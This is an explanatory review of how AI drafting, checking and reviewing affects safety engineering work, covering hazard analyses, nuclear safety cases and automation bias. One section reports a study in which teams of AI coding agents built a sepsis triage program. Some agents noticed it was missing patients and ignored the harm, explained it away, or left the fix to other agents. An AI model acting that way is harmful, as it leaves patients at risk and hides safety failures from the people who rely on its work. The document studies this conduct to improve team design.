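The AI also contributes almost nothing to the 88%. Siddique assumes that 12% of hazards fall in a blind spot that everyone shares, so no team can find more than 88%. Under the same formula, three people without an AI would find about 87.8%, so the AI adds about 0.15 points, or one hazard in 650. Within the model, the figure is therefore good evidence for having three people work separately, but very little evidence about AI.

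The result is different for an engineer who works alone. The formula for independent analysis gives a lone engineer only 77.5%, because it adds the shared blind spot to the 15% that the engineer was already assumed to miss. The 88% is therefore not really comparable with the 85% baseline. Under the same formula, a separate AI analysis raises the lone engineer's figure from 77.5% to 84.3%, a gain of almost seven points. An independent AI would help a small firm with one safety engineer much more than a firm with three.

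Engineer-first work has the highest figure. The engineer finds 85% of the hazards as usual, and the AI then looks for the rest. Siddique assumes that the engineer's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of what it suggests, which gives 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90. The paper defines this arrangement as one where time pressure affects the engineer's initial analysis, but the formula omits this effect. With the same cut as in AI-first review, the engineer would find 51% and the AI would bring this to about 67%, no better than the 68% for AI-first review. The gain over an engineer working alone disappears once the engineer loses about 8% of the analysis time. In this model, the schedule therefore matters as much as the order of work, and a manager who adopted engineer-first work to shorten the analysis would probably lose the benefit.

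When the AI does only support tasks, the result can never be better than the engineer's own, because the AI adds no hazards to the analysis. The benefit is that those tasks take 30% less time. A project includes dozens of analyses, and Siddique would have the safety team choose an arrangement for each one, much as Tan would have engineers choose a rule for each task.

### Others who would test the pair

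Some researchers start from the same premise and are much more optimistic. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. According to Radpour, a hazard gets through only if both the person and the AI miss it. If a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they find 94%. If a tired researcher on a night shift finds only 50%, the AI would raise the total to 85%.

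This calculation assumes that the researcher and the AI make mistakes independently and that the researcher searches just as well with the AI present. With Siddique's values for the four mechanisms, the 94% falls to 72%, which is less than the researcher would find alone. Radpour recognises that uncritical deference to the AI is the most dangerous case, and wants the AI to provide an extra audit of human work. This is closer to Siddique's engineer-first or independent arrangements than to AI-first review. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which arrangement people will use.

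Testing people and AI together would help to settle this. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend doing so on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They tested 450 nursing students and 12 nurses this way. The participants' decisions improved when the AI was right and became much worse when it was badly wrong. An average over all the cases would have hidden this difference. Medical regulators have accepted at least the general idea. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, from the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, repeats an earlier principle that developers should focus on "the performance of the human-AI team". The main rules on engineering tools contain nothing as explicit.

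### Lost responsibility in teams of AI agents

Siddique's model has a single AI, but a company may also divide a job among several AI agents, which can leave a hazard that no agent is responsible for. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tasks and found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with their intended values. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

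In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while the budget allowed treatment for only 14 people.

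In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project-manager agent split it into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent, with all the agents running on the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

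In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in a team. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or said that fixing it was another agent's job. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically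 accounted for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers could randomly assign agents to teams but not control these behaviours.

Having the agents check each other did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, mutual review among the coders and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In another version, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. None of these closed the gap. A group chat helped some models but not others.

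Naming one coder as safety lead worked much better. On average across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught rose 26 points over the ordinary team's, about the same as the 24-point advantage of a single agent. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points. The specification alone added 15 points without making the agents test more, apparently because it made them more cautious within their own modules.

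The difference between the safety lead and the reviewers probably comes from their different duties. Reviewers approved one module at a time, and every module can be correct while the whole program sends sick patients home. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file to fix it. When every coder had that duty, each could leave it to someone else. The statistical analysis did not cover the review arrangements, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

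The results have limits for engineering. Because the two goals conflicted, the experiment measured which goal the agents put first, and a team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less. The teams were compared with a single agent, whose choice was not necessarily right. The safety lead alone added only 1.5 points on the news recommender, compared with 8.5 for the lead and specification together. All the models came from one company.

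The finding applies fairly directly to design offices that use teams of agents. If separate agents size a pressure vessel, its relief valve and its controller, and other agents review each calculation, someone still needs to test how the whole system responds when pressure rises. That should be a named person, or at least a named agent, who can send back any of the three calculations.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to teams of people. Psychologists have long studied diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders, but human double-checking seems to retain some of its value. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched images for rare targets one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, yet the pairs still found more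 targets than people working alone. An engineering firm would be wrong to drop its human reviews just because reviews among Claude agents failed.

The experiment is more useful for deciding what a responsible engineer should do. An engineer who follows the design from the start, tests the assembled result and can order changes has much the same role as the safety lead. An engineer who only signs finished sections is closer to the reviewers, even though both signatures may have the same legal standing. This supports NSPE's strict definition of "responsible charge". Unlike the agents' lead, a human lead would have a manager and a deadline.

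### What an assessor would ask for

Two FMEA tables can look identical even when an engineer thought through every line of one and merely accepted an AI's draft of the other. Siddique therefore wants independent assessors to ask both whether an analysis is adequate and how the company produced it. They would ask which arrangement the company used for each activity and where each safety claim came from. If the AI went first, they would also ask for evidence that the AI performs well enough on comparable work.

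For the home-care robot, an assessor might ask for the engineer's own hazard list and the date it was finished, along with the AI's original list and the time the engineer first saw it. The assessor would compare the hours planned for the engineer's analysis with the hours spent, and look at which hazards the team rejected and why. A company could also remove a few known hazards from an AI's list and see whether its reviewers noticed. This would test the reviewers and the AI together when the AI performs badly, as Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend.

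Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose the engineer lists 34 hazards, the AI lists 26, and 22 appear on both lists. The AI found 22 of the engineer's 34, or about 65%. If the AI's 26 hazards are also about 65% of all the hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if the engineer and the AI tend to overlook the same hazards. An assessor can't make the estimate at all if the engineer began with the AI's list.

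A sceptical manager would object that this takes too long. Siddique's example of time pressure is a cut from 40 hours of analysis to 24. An engineer-first arrangement needs the full 40, plus time to consider the AI's suggestions and keep the records, so the company gets a better analysis but not a faster one. Many companies buy the tool for speed. They might accept the longer analysis for a reactor's protection system, but probably not for every bracket.

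The records are also hard to verify, although software can document the AI's side well. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) logs the time, model and settings of every call to a language model, along with digital fingerprints of the prompt and response. An engineer who wants to export a report with unresolved errors must give a reason, which the tool stores. By default, the tool keeps the fingerprints without the text, so an assessor could confirm that a document is unchanged but might not be able to read what the engineer asked. The log also can't show what the engineer had thought of beforehand or whether they had consulted another chatbot.

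People do break such rules even after agreeing to them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the machine-learning conference caught 398 reviewers breaking rules on language models that they had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. An engineer whose manager is asking for an overdue safety case would have at least as much reason to look at the AI's list early and backdate their own.

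Even honest and complete records may not show that people find fewer faults when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently checked them. The robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups spent about the same time and searched about the same area, and both reported trying hard. An assessor who saw only the logs would have judged them equally thorough. Removing known hazards from a list and seeing whether reviewers notice would be more likely to reveal the difference, and the company would not have to prove who saw what.

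## The view that generative AI should stay out of safety demonstrations

Some nuclear safety specialists would object to an AI-generated list of hazards even if it were perfect, because they think the people responsible for a plant need to work out its dangers themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf argued this in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies. They were responding to companies such as Microsoft and Westinghouse, which promote AI for drafting the documents a reactor needs for its licence.

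Opponents of using generative AI in safety demonstrations argue that licensing, from the choice of site to decommissioning, is meant to ensure that those responsible for the risks understand and control them. Engineers identify hazards, compare possible designs and work out why the chosen one is safe, and the paperwork records that reasoning. If an AI writes the documents, a company may have the record without anyone having done the reasoning.

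Suppose a safety case correctly states that a relief valve must open at 80 bar because one weld in the vessel weakens when hot. Ten years later, the operators want to raise the setting to 85 bar because the valve keeps opening unnecessarily. An engineer who worked out the original figure will probably remember the weld, but one who approved an AI's paragraph about it may remember only that the case passed review, and may not think to reread the paragraph.

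Guerra and Khlaaf's history of nuclear regulation describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where fairly minor equipment failures led to a partial meltdown. The operators lacked the information and training to work out the right response, and deliberately suspended their most essential safety system. The accident is good evidence that poor understanding is dangerous, but not that AI drafting would cause poor understanding, since people had written that plant's documents.

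### The duty to understand the hazards

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes this duty explicit in the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. Principle FP.4 in the 2014 edition, which Guerra and Khlaaf quote, requires dutyholders (the organisations legally responsible for nuclear sites) to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through a "comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". A correct document is therefore not enough if nobody at the organisation can explain it.

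The nuclear industry also requires "suitably qualified and experienced" people for this work, a requirement that Guerra and Khlaaf think Microsoft's proposal overlooks. In one of the proposal's examples, a user asks a model to describe a diagram of an intake well from a licence renewal application. In another, the user asks it to adapt a simple table of permits for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf say that nobody who needed help to understand the diagram or the table would be allowed to work on licensing. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but an expert might also ask for the table to save time.

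ONR published a draft revision of its principles for consultation in July 2026. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps the duty to demonstrate understanding, but now through a "suitable and sufficient safety assessment", and drops the word "process". The old wording made the process part of the requirement, but a company could now argue that a good assessment meets the principle however the company produced it. ONR may not have intended this, since "suitable and sufficient" is a standard phrase in British safety law and one aim of the revision was to shorten the text.

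The draft also allows AI in safety cases. The owner of the case should apply "appropriate oversight" to anything AI generates and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. Competent people within the dutyholder's organisation should still own the case, and the licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. ONR therefore agrees with Guerra and Khlaaf about responsibility for safety, but not about excluding AI. The paragraph on AI uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" used for dutyholders in the fundamental principles.

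ONR (2025) planned "AI-enhanced drafting" as one of three phases of the review of the principles. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) confirms that it used AI with human oversight but does not identify which passages AI influenced. ONR plans to publish the final version of the principles by the end of 2026.

### Why the struggle may be part of the work

People find safety cases hard to write, which is one reason companies want to automate them. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a structured argument about safety, security or something else. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes between people who produce a good case because of the struggle, since the effort makes them understand the system, and people who produce one despite it.

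An engineer who spends two days trying to explain why two pressure sensors cannot fail together may discover that they share a power supply, while two days of renumbering references will usually uncover nothing. An AI could save the engineer two days on either task, and the company's records would show the same saving for both.

This account is plausible, but Bloomfield offers it as a way of framing experiments and has not tested it. Rather than exclude AI, Bloomfield proposes to separate producing the document from the essential understanding, and to automate mainly the document production. In one research tool, people supply "theories", reusable arguments for particular methods of assurance, and a program assembles the claims and evidence into a case. Reviewers then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to this system. Bloomfield calls the rest of the work "knitting",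 but also lists the difficulty of understanding the theories as a possible problem. Bloomfield expects that companies, which now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

### What the NASA review found

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for these uses. They had seen this enthusiasm in, for example, a Federal Aviation Administration roadmap that suggested AI could generate certification documents automatically.

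They found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, including four workshop papers and four preprints. (Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, says the review covered at least 42 works and may be counting differently.) Seven of the 14 proposed using a model to write all or part of an argument. Six proposed using one to find defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), and four proposed using one to translate parts of an argument into a formal notation.

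Only eight papers described a test of whether the idea worked. Some quizzed the model on the notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether it could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had identified. But the arguments in these tests were small academic examples, and they came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen them. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

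The review also found no study that compared the costs of different methods, although six of the 14 works gave cost as a motive. Graydon and Lehman doubt that the savings are large, because most of the expense is in the thinking and automation may save only the typing. The question still seemed open in US nuclear work a year later, when NRIC's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) listed the comparison of costs and benefits in its roadmap for future evaluation.

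No one had studied how well people supervise a model that writes safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising is a different task from writing, so the fact that people make mistakes is not enough reason to use a machine. They worry that automation would make the necessary thinking both harder and more tempting to skip. They also question whether the model should be compared with an unaided writer. If a model has learned common objections from past arguments, a company could give its engineers the same objections as a checklist.

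Vendors sometimes propose improving a model by training it on past safety cases. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the NASA researchers reply that text resembling old objections cannot be expected to reflect new knowledge about how safety arguments go wrong. In the case of the Sleipner platform, for example, reviewers had accepted similar skewed elements on an earlier platform, so a model trained on the records available in 1990 would likely have accepted them again.

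The objection is weaker if the model also receives the design, because it can then look for faults specific to that plant. But an engineer with 40 new objections to a reactor's safety case still has to judge which of them matter, and there may be no proof either way.

The review found an absence of evidence. This is a strong argument against claims that AI-written safety cases are proven, but a much weaker one for keeping AI out altogether, because it does not show that using AI causes harm.

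### Which objections depend on accuracy

Guerra and Khlaaf combine two kinds of objection, and a better model would answer only some of them.

| Objection | Would it apply to a perfect drafter? |
|---|---|
| Models invent facts and misread regulations | No |
| Small changes in wording change the answer | No |
| Reviewers trust convincing text that contains errors | No |
| Careful review takes longer than writing | Yes, until someone can show that the drafter is perfect |
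| The people responsible do not learn the hazards | Yes |
| Staff lose ownership of safety and stop learning from incidents | Yes |
| AI companies gain access to sensitive nuclear information | Yes, if they run the model |

The accuracy figures in the report are out of date because they come from models from 2024 and early 2025. The report cites a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50%, and medical research in which small wording changes cut accuracy by up to 38%. Guerra and Khlaaf compare such results with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. This comparison is also doubtful. The factual test required models to answer from memory, while a licensing tool can look things up, and a score on difficult questions does not measure how often a document contains a dangerous error.

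They also cite reports that newer models hallucinate more (present false information as fact). Those reports date from 2025, and models differ in how often they guess, so a licensee would have to test the model it plans to use.

Newer results on engineering tasks are mixed. In the wing-spar study, Claude Opus 5.5 passed every check on the part's shape on its first attempt, but only 18% of the CAD programs that Singh and colleagues collected from eight models from 2025 and 2026 met the stated requirements. Neither test involved safety documents. Both also gave the model a finished specification, whereas much of the work in a safety case is deciding which problems need solving.

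The claim about review time is harder to assess. Guerra and Khlaaf expect careful checking of AI text to take longer than writing without AI, and cite a METR trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. That trial used tools from early 2025 and concerned code. The Energy Department reported how long drafting took in its test but not how long review took, so the test does not settle the question. Even if the drafts were perfect, a company would have to keep reviewing them in full until it could show that they were reliable.

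Guerra and Khlaaf also fear that giving AI companies nuclear data could help spread nuclear weapons, and that attackers could tamper with a model or its training data. A licensee could reduce the first risk by running a model on its own servers, but that would not help its staff understand the plant.

The objection about understanding is the most durable, but it may also rule out consultants, whom companies already hire to write parts of their safety cases. The licensee's staff then have to learn the reasoning by reading and asking questions. If that is acceptable with a consultant, supporters of the view need to explain why it would not be with an accurate AI that can also answer questions. They could answer that a consultant also understands the plant, can be called to account and might refuse to sign. Those differences are real, but they mainly concern accountability. It is not known whether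 an engineer learns less by questioning an AI than by questioning a consultant.

### Whether people understand the cases they write now

Defenders of AI can also reply that many existing safety cases do little to improve anyone's understanding. A case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Engineers often start from templates based on earlier successful cases and fill in the details of their own system, so they can easily copy an argument without checking whether it still applies. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

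Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026) recounts that offshore safety cases followed an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. They have become uncomfortably long. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes new guidance meant to help dutyholders restore safety cases to their original purpose as practical tools for managing risk. ONR would probably not need to restore that purpose if most cases already served it.

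This weakens the argument that AI would destroy understanding, because someone who copied a paragraph from an old case learned little from it anyway. But it does not show that AI would help. If length is part of the problem, a tool that can write 208 pages in a day could easily make it worse. AI could instead shorten a case or find contradictions in it, and a company would have to decide which of these uses it wanted.

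The more constructive reply is that AI can find gaps in assurance cases. A presentation at the Software Certification Consortium (2025) pointed out that these cases are often large, informal and error-prone, and that language models make it possible to analyse informal arguments with little effort. Bloomfield tried this by having ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract the claims from a project report and look for defeaters. The two lists shared many core risks, such as incomplete requirements and unsound tools, but each also included some the other lacked. Neither contained the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although the models did find its general class.

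Bloomfield thinks this kind of dialogue can help people understand a case. But almost anything can be a defeater, so a long list can hide the few that matter. Bloomfield also found the exercise "somewhat addictive" and capable of displacing actual thinking. This is another reason for engineers to write down their own objections first. If they do, the AI challenges their reasoning without replacing it, and the objection about understanding becomes much weaker.

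### Where clerical help ends

Supporters of this view could still accept AI for clerical work. Graydon and Lehman distinguish typing from thinking, and Bloomfield distinguishes producing a document from understanding it. On that basis, an AI could format tables, number sections, fix references, search for records and convert an approved document into another template. People would identify the hazards, choose the controls, judge the evidence and write the argument that connects them. Guerra and Khlaaf would probably allow less, since they warn that models overgeneralise even when summarising research.

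Many tasks fall on both sides of this line. Translating a claim into formal notation, for example, can change its meaning even though the task looks clerical. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro reduce 285 real safety claims to simple subject-verb-object statements and then turn them back into English. In 36 cases (13%), the model changed or lost some of the meaning, such as the clause "necessary to support safe operations".

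Translating the claims back into English did not guarantee that people would notice a change in meaning. Some of the claims were headings without a verb, such as "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply one. If it chose "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the English version would also use the word "adequate" and match the model's translation. The safety case would then claim that the assessment was good, when the original had established at most that someone had done it. A current model would probably make fewer such changes, but a reviewer would still need to understand the claim to notice one.

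Conversion has the same problem. In the Energy Department's test, the tool had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. A search is no longer just clerical when it finds nothing and someone writes "no relevant incidents" in the safety case, because the result has become a safety claim. Bloomfield also suggests that editorial problems can lead to eureka moments. For example, an engineer who cannot decide which section a hazard belongs in may realise that two systems share it.

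The line would also be hard to enforce. Readers can't tell from a finished paragraph who thought of the argument, and an engineer who asks an AI to improve a sentence may accept a stronger claim without noticing. In its draft, ONR asks companies to disclose "substantial influence" but leaves them to decide what is substantial. A complete ban would be clearer, but it would also rule out using AI to search for gaps, and people could break it just as easily.

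The nuclear industry seems to be moving towards guidance and evaluation instead. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, has published a strategy that calls for guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety case support. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues, proposes a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear work. The framework tests both the system and its users. Neither approach requires separating clerical work from reasoning in advance.

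Regulators could also test understanding directly. An inspector could ask the engineer responsible for the pressure vessel to explain, without consulting the document, why the valve opens at 80 bar, what would make that figure unsafe and which piece of evidence is weakest. This would reveal someone who had copied an old safety case, relied too heavily on a consultant or approved an AI's draft without understanding it. An interview can cover only a few topics, and the engineer might have learned the answers the night before, possibly from an AI, but an engineer who prepared this way would still have learned about safety issues such as the weld.

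## Do engineers and domain checks catch the AI's errors?

An engineer who can explain why a relief valve opens at 80 bar may still have missed an AI's mistake on the next page. The number of mistakes left after review depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. A company needs both figures to tell how safe its documents are.

Most research on AI in safety engineering measures the AI's error rate. Evidence on how well reviewers catch errors comes mainly from medicine, the military and laboratory experiments, so applying it to engineers takes some guesswork.

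### How often AI gets a hazard analysis wrong

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same instructions and the same diagram of a plant's pipes, vessels and instruments. The researchers compared each model's HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% on a standard measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning.

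A worksheet can evidently look much like an expert's even when most of its scenarios are unsound, so a hurried reviewer could miss the errors. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If 37% of those were valid, a reviewer would have to check all 34 to keep about 13. LLAMA produced a worksheet for about one cent, so checking would account for nearly all the cost of such a study. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as telling an operator to close a valve, where an engineer might prefer to change the design. The test used only one diagram, and the validity figure doesn't account for scenarios the models missed.

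*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on consumer products such as fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. In November 2023 the model listed ways each product could fail and put them in an FMEA table, with scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Thirteen product-safety professionals then made 24 assessments of the results.

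| Part of the analysis | Share of assessments rating it good or better |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 79% |
| Accuracy of the failure modes | 71% |
| Severity scores | 46% |
| Detection scores | 35% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% |

The model was better at suggesting failures than at judging how likely or serious they were. But its list for the fire extinguisher left out the pressure vessel, which one expert noted is so critical that a third party must inspect it regularly. A current model would probably include it. The 79% for completeness is also only the experts' opinion, since they had no complete list to compare with. The survey also included a direct question about which failure modes were missing, and an engineer reviewing a draft before a deadline may never ask that.

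Studies that used AI for STPA have also found it inadequate on its own. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that using it without human intervention may be inadequate because it is unreliable. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems method on their own. Both produced weak analyses, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

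Two earlier results that people still often cite in arguments about AI and safety are now mostly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst chat with ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique reports that 64% of the responses contained something useful. Siddique also reports that in 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed in an STPA. Both studies measured the AI's output, and neither figure predicts how a 2026 model would do or how many errors a reviewer would miss.

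An average score can also hide where a model is weak. According to Siddique, the 2026 benchmark *From hallucinations to hazards* found significant variation between categories of hazard. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on data from several sensors at once. The models nearly always recognised a violation when one reading exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its own limit.

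Whether a warning is justified in such a case depends on how much margin the limits already include, and the test covered monitoring rather than design. Still, it suggests that these models were best at comparing a reading with a limit, which a few lines of ordinary code can do, and weaker at the harder part of a hazard analysis, such as noticing that high pressure, high temperature and some corrosion together threaten a vessel.

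The way an engineer phrases a task can cause omissions too. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a set task, leave out safety signals they would otherwise report. An AI asked only to check the welds on a vessel might therefore not mention that the drawing has no relief valve. An engineer could easily guard against this by running the model again with a broader question.

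Most of the models in these studies are at least a year or two old. *SAFARI* (2026) is more current and closer to practice, since it evaluates several frontier models on real hazard analyses from the car industry. Engineers describe a hazardous event, such as losing the brakes on a wet motorway. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often cars are in that situation and how well a driver could control it. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an ASIL. A program can check the conversion perfectly, but the event and the ratings depend on judgement.

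This makes scores on real analyses hard to interpret. If the answer key is a company's own past analysis, a model that finds a hazard the company missed will appear to be wrong.

### AI-written code for vehicles

Code gives reviewers an advantage because they can run it. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tests six models, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, on four safety-related programming tasks. The team, several of whom work at Volvo Group, propose a series of automatic sanity checks on the generated code to reduce human reviewers' work, and they catalogued the most frequent faults for those reviewers.

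The study measures the AI's faults, but not whether the catalogue helps reviewers find more of them. Reviewers who use a catalogue might even pay less attention to faults that are not in it. The case for the automatic checks is stronger, although code that passes its tests can still be unacceptable, as METR found with ordinary software.

### How often reviewers notice

Siddique relies on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to the way attention works rather than to carelessness. In their account, people with many things to watch give less attention to those a machine is already handling. If they are right, reminding reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much.

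*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts an inflated capacity for a relief valve. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as reverse flow through a pump. Researchers have mostly studied errors of commission because they are easier to measure, but errors of omission are probably more dangerous in safety engineering.

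In the best-known experiment with professionals, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to some of 758 consultants. It improved their work on some tasks but made them 19 percentage points worse on tasks outside its abilities, as Siddique recounts. AI has since improved enough that many of those tasks would now be within its abilities, but it is less clear that people have become better at noticing when a task is beyond it.

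A newer experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, the advice moved the expert's estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

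That figure understates how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include some where the AI was right. The experts had also written down their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which an engineer who receives a finished draft has not done. Time pressure did not make the experts give in more often, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

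In other recent results, the rate varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0% in a US Military Academy sample and 3.9% in a general public sample, counting only errors of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting an error in a safety document usually takes a lot of effort. For example, a reviewer who rejects one load case may have to ask for a new analysis and explain the delay.

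The worst results from laboratory studies probably exaggerate how readily engineers accept wrong values from an AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. All four that did not find bias had tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. A chartered engineer who is responsible for a design has far more reason to check than someone paid a few cents per judgement.

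The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues is still among the most useful studies of omissions. Students who checked boards after a robot let through 34% of the defects it had missed, while students working alone let through 16% of those defects. If engineers behave similarly, a company that used its reviewers' record on human drafts to predict how many errors they would miss in AI drafts would expect fewer than half the errors that actually get through.

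It is unknown whether engineers behave similarly. Siddique called for controlled studies in which safety engineers perform the same hazard analysis under different arrangements with AI. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so any claim that expert review makes AI drafts safe is an assumption.

Such a study would not be very expensive. To distinguish detection rates of 84% and 66%, researchers would need roughly 90 planted errors in each group, or 18 engineers per group with five errors each. In practice they would need somewhat more, because an engineer who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. A single large engineering company could probably recruit enough people. Agreeing on which omissions count as errors would be harder.

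Research from other fields suggests two ways to help reviewers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, but they help when verifying the answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation of how an AI sized a valve could therefore help, since an engineer can check each step, but a persuasive account of why a hazard list is complete might do harm.

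### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

A company worried about tired reviewers might also have a language model review the safety case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tried this in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four published assurance cases, including those for a drug infusion pump and a car's lane management system. They wrote 960 reviews across four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repetitions.

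The models gave similar average marks, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors), but on individual reviews they agreed about as often as expected by chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was negative in nine of twelve comparisons and never reached 0.15. These values may be low partly because raters who nearly always choose a 2, 3 or 4 will often agree by luck, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Even so, a company could not treat a mark from one of these models as a measurement of the safety case.

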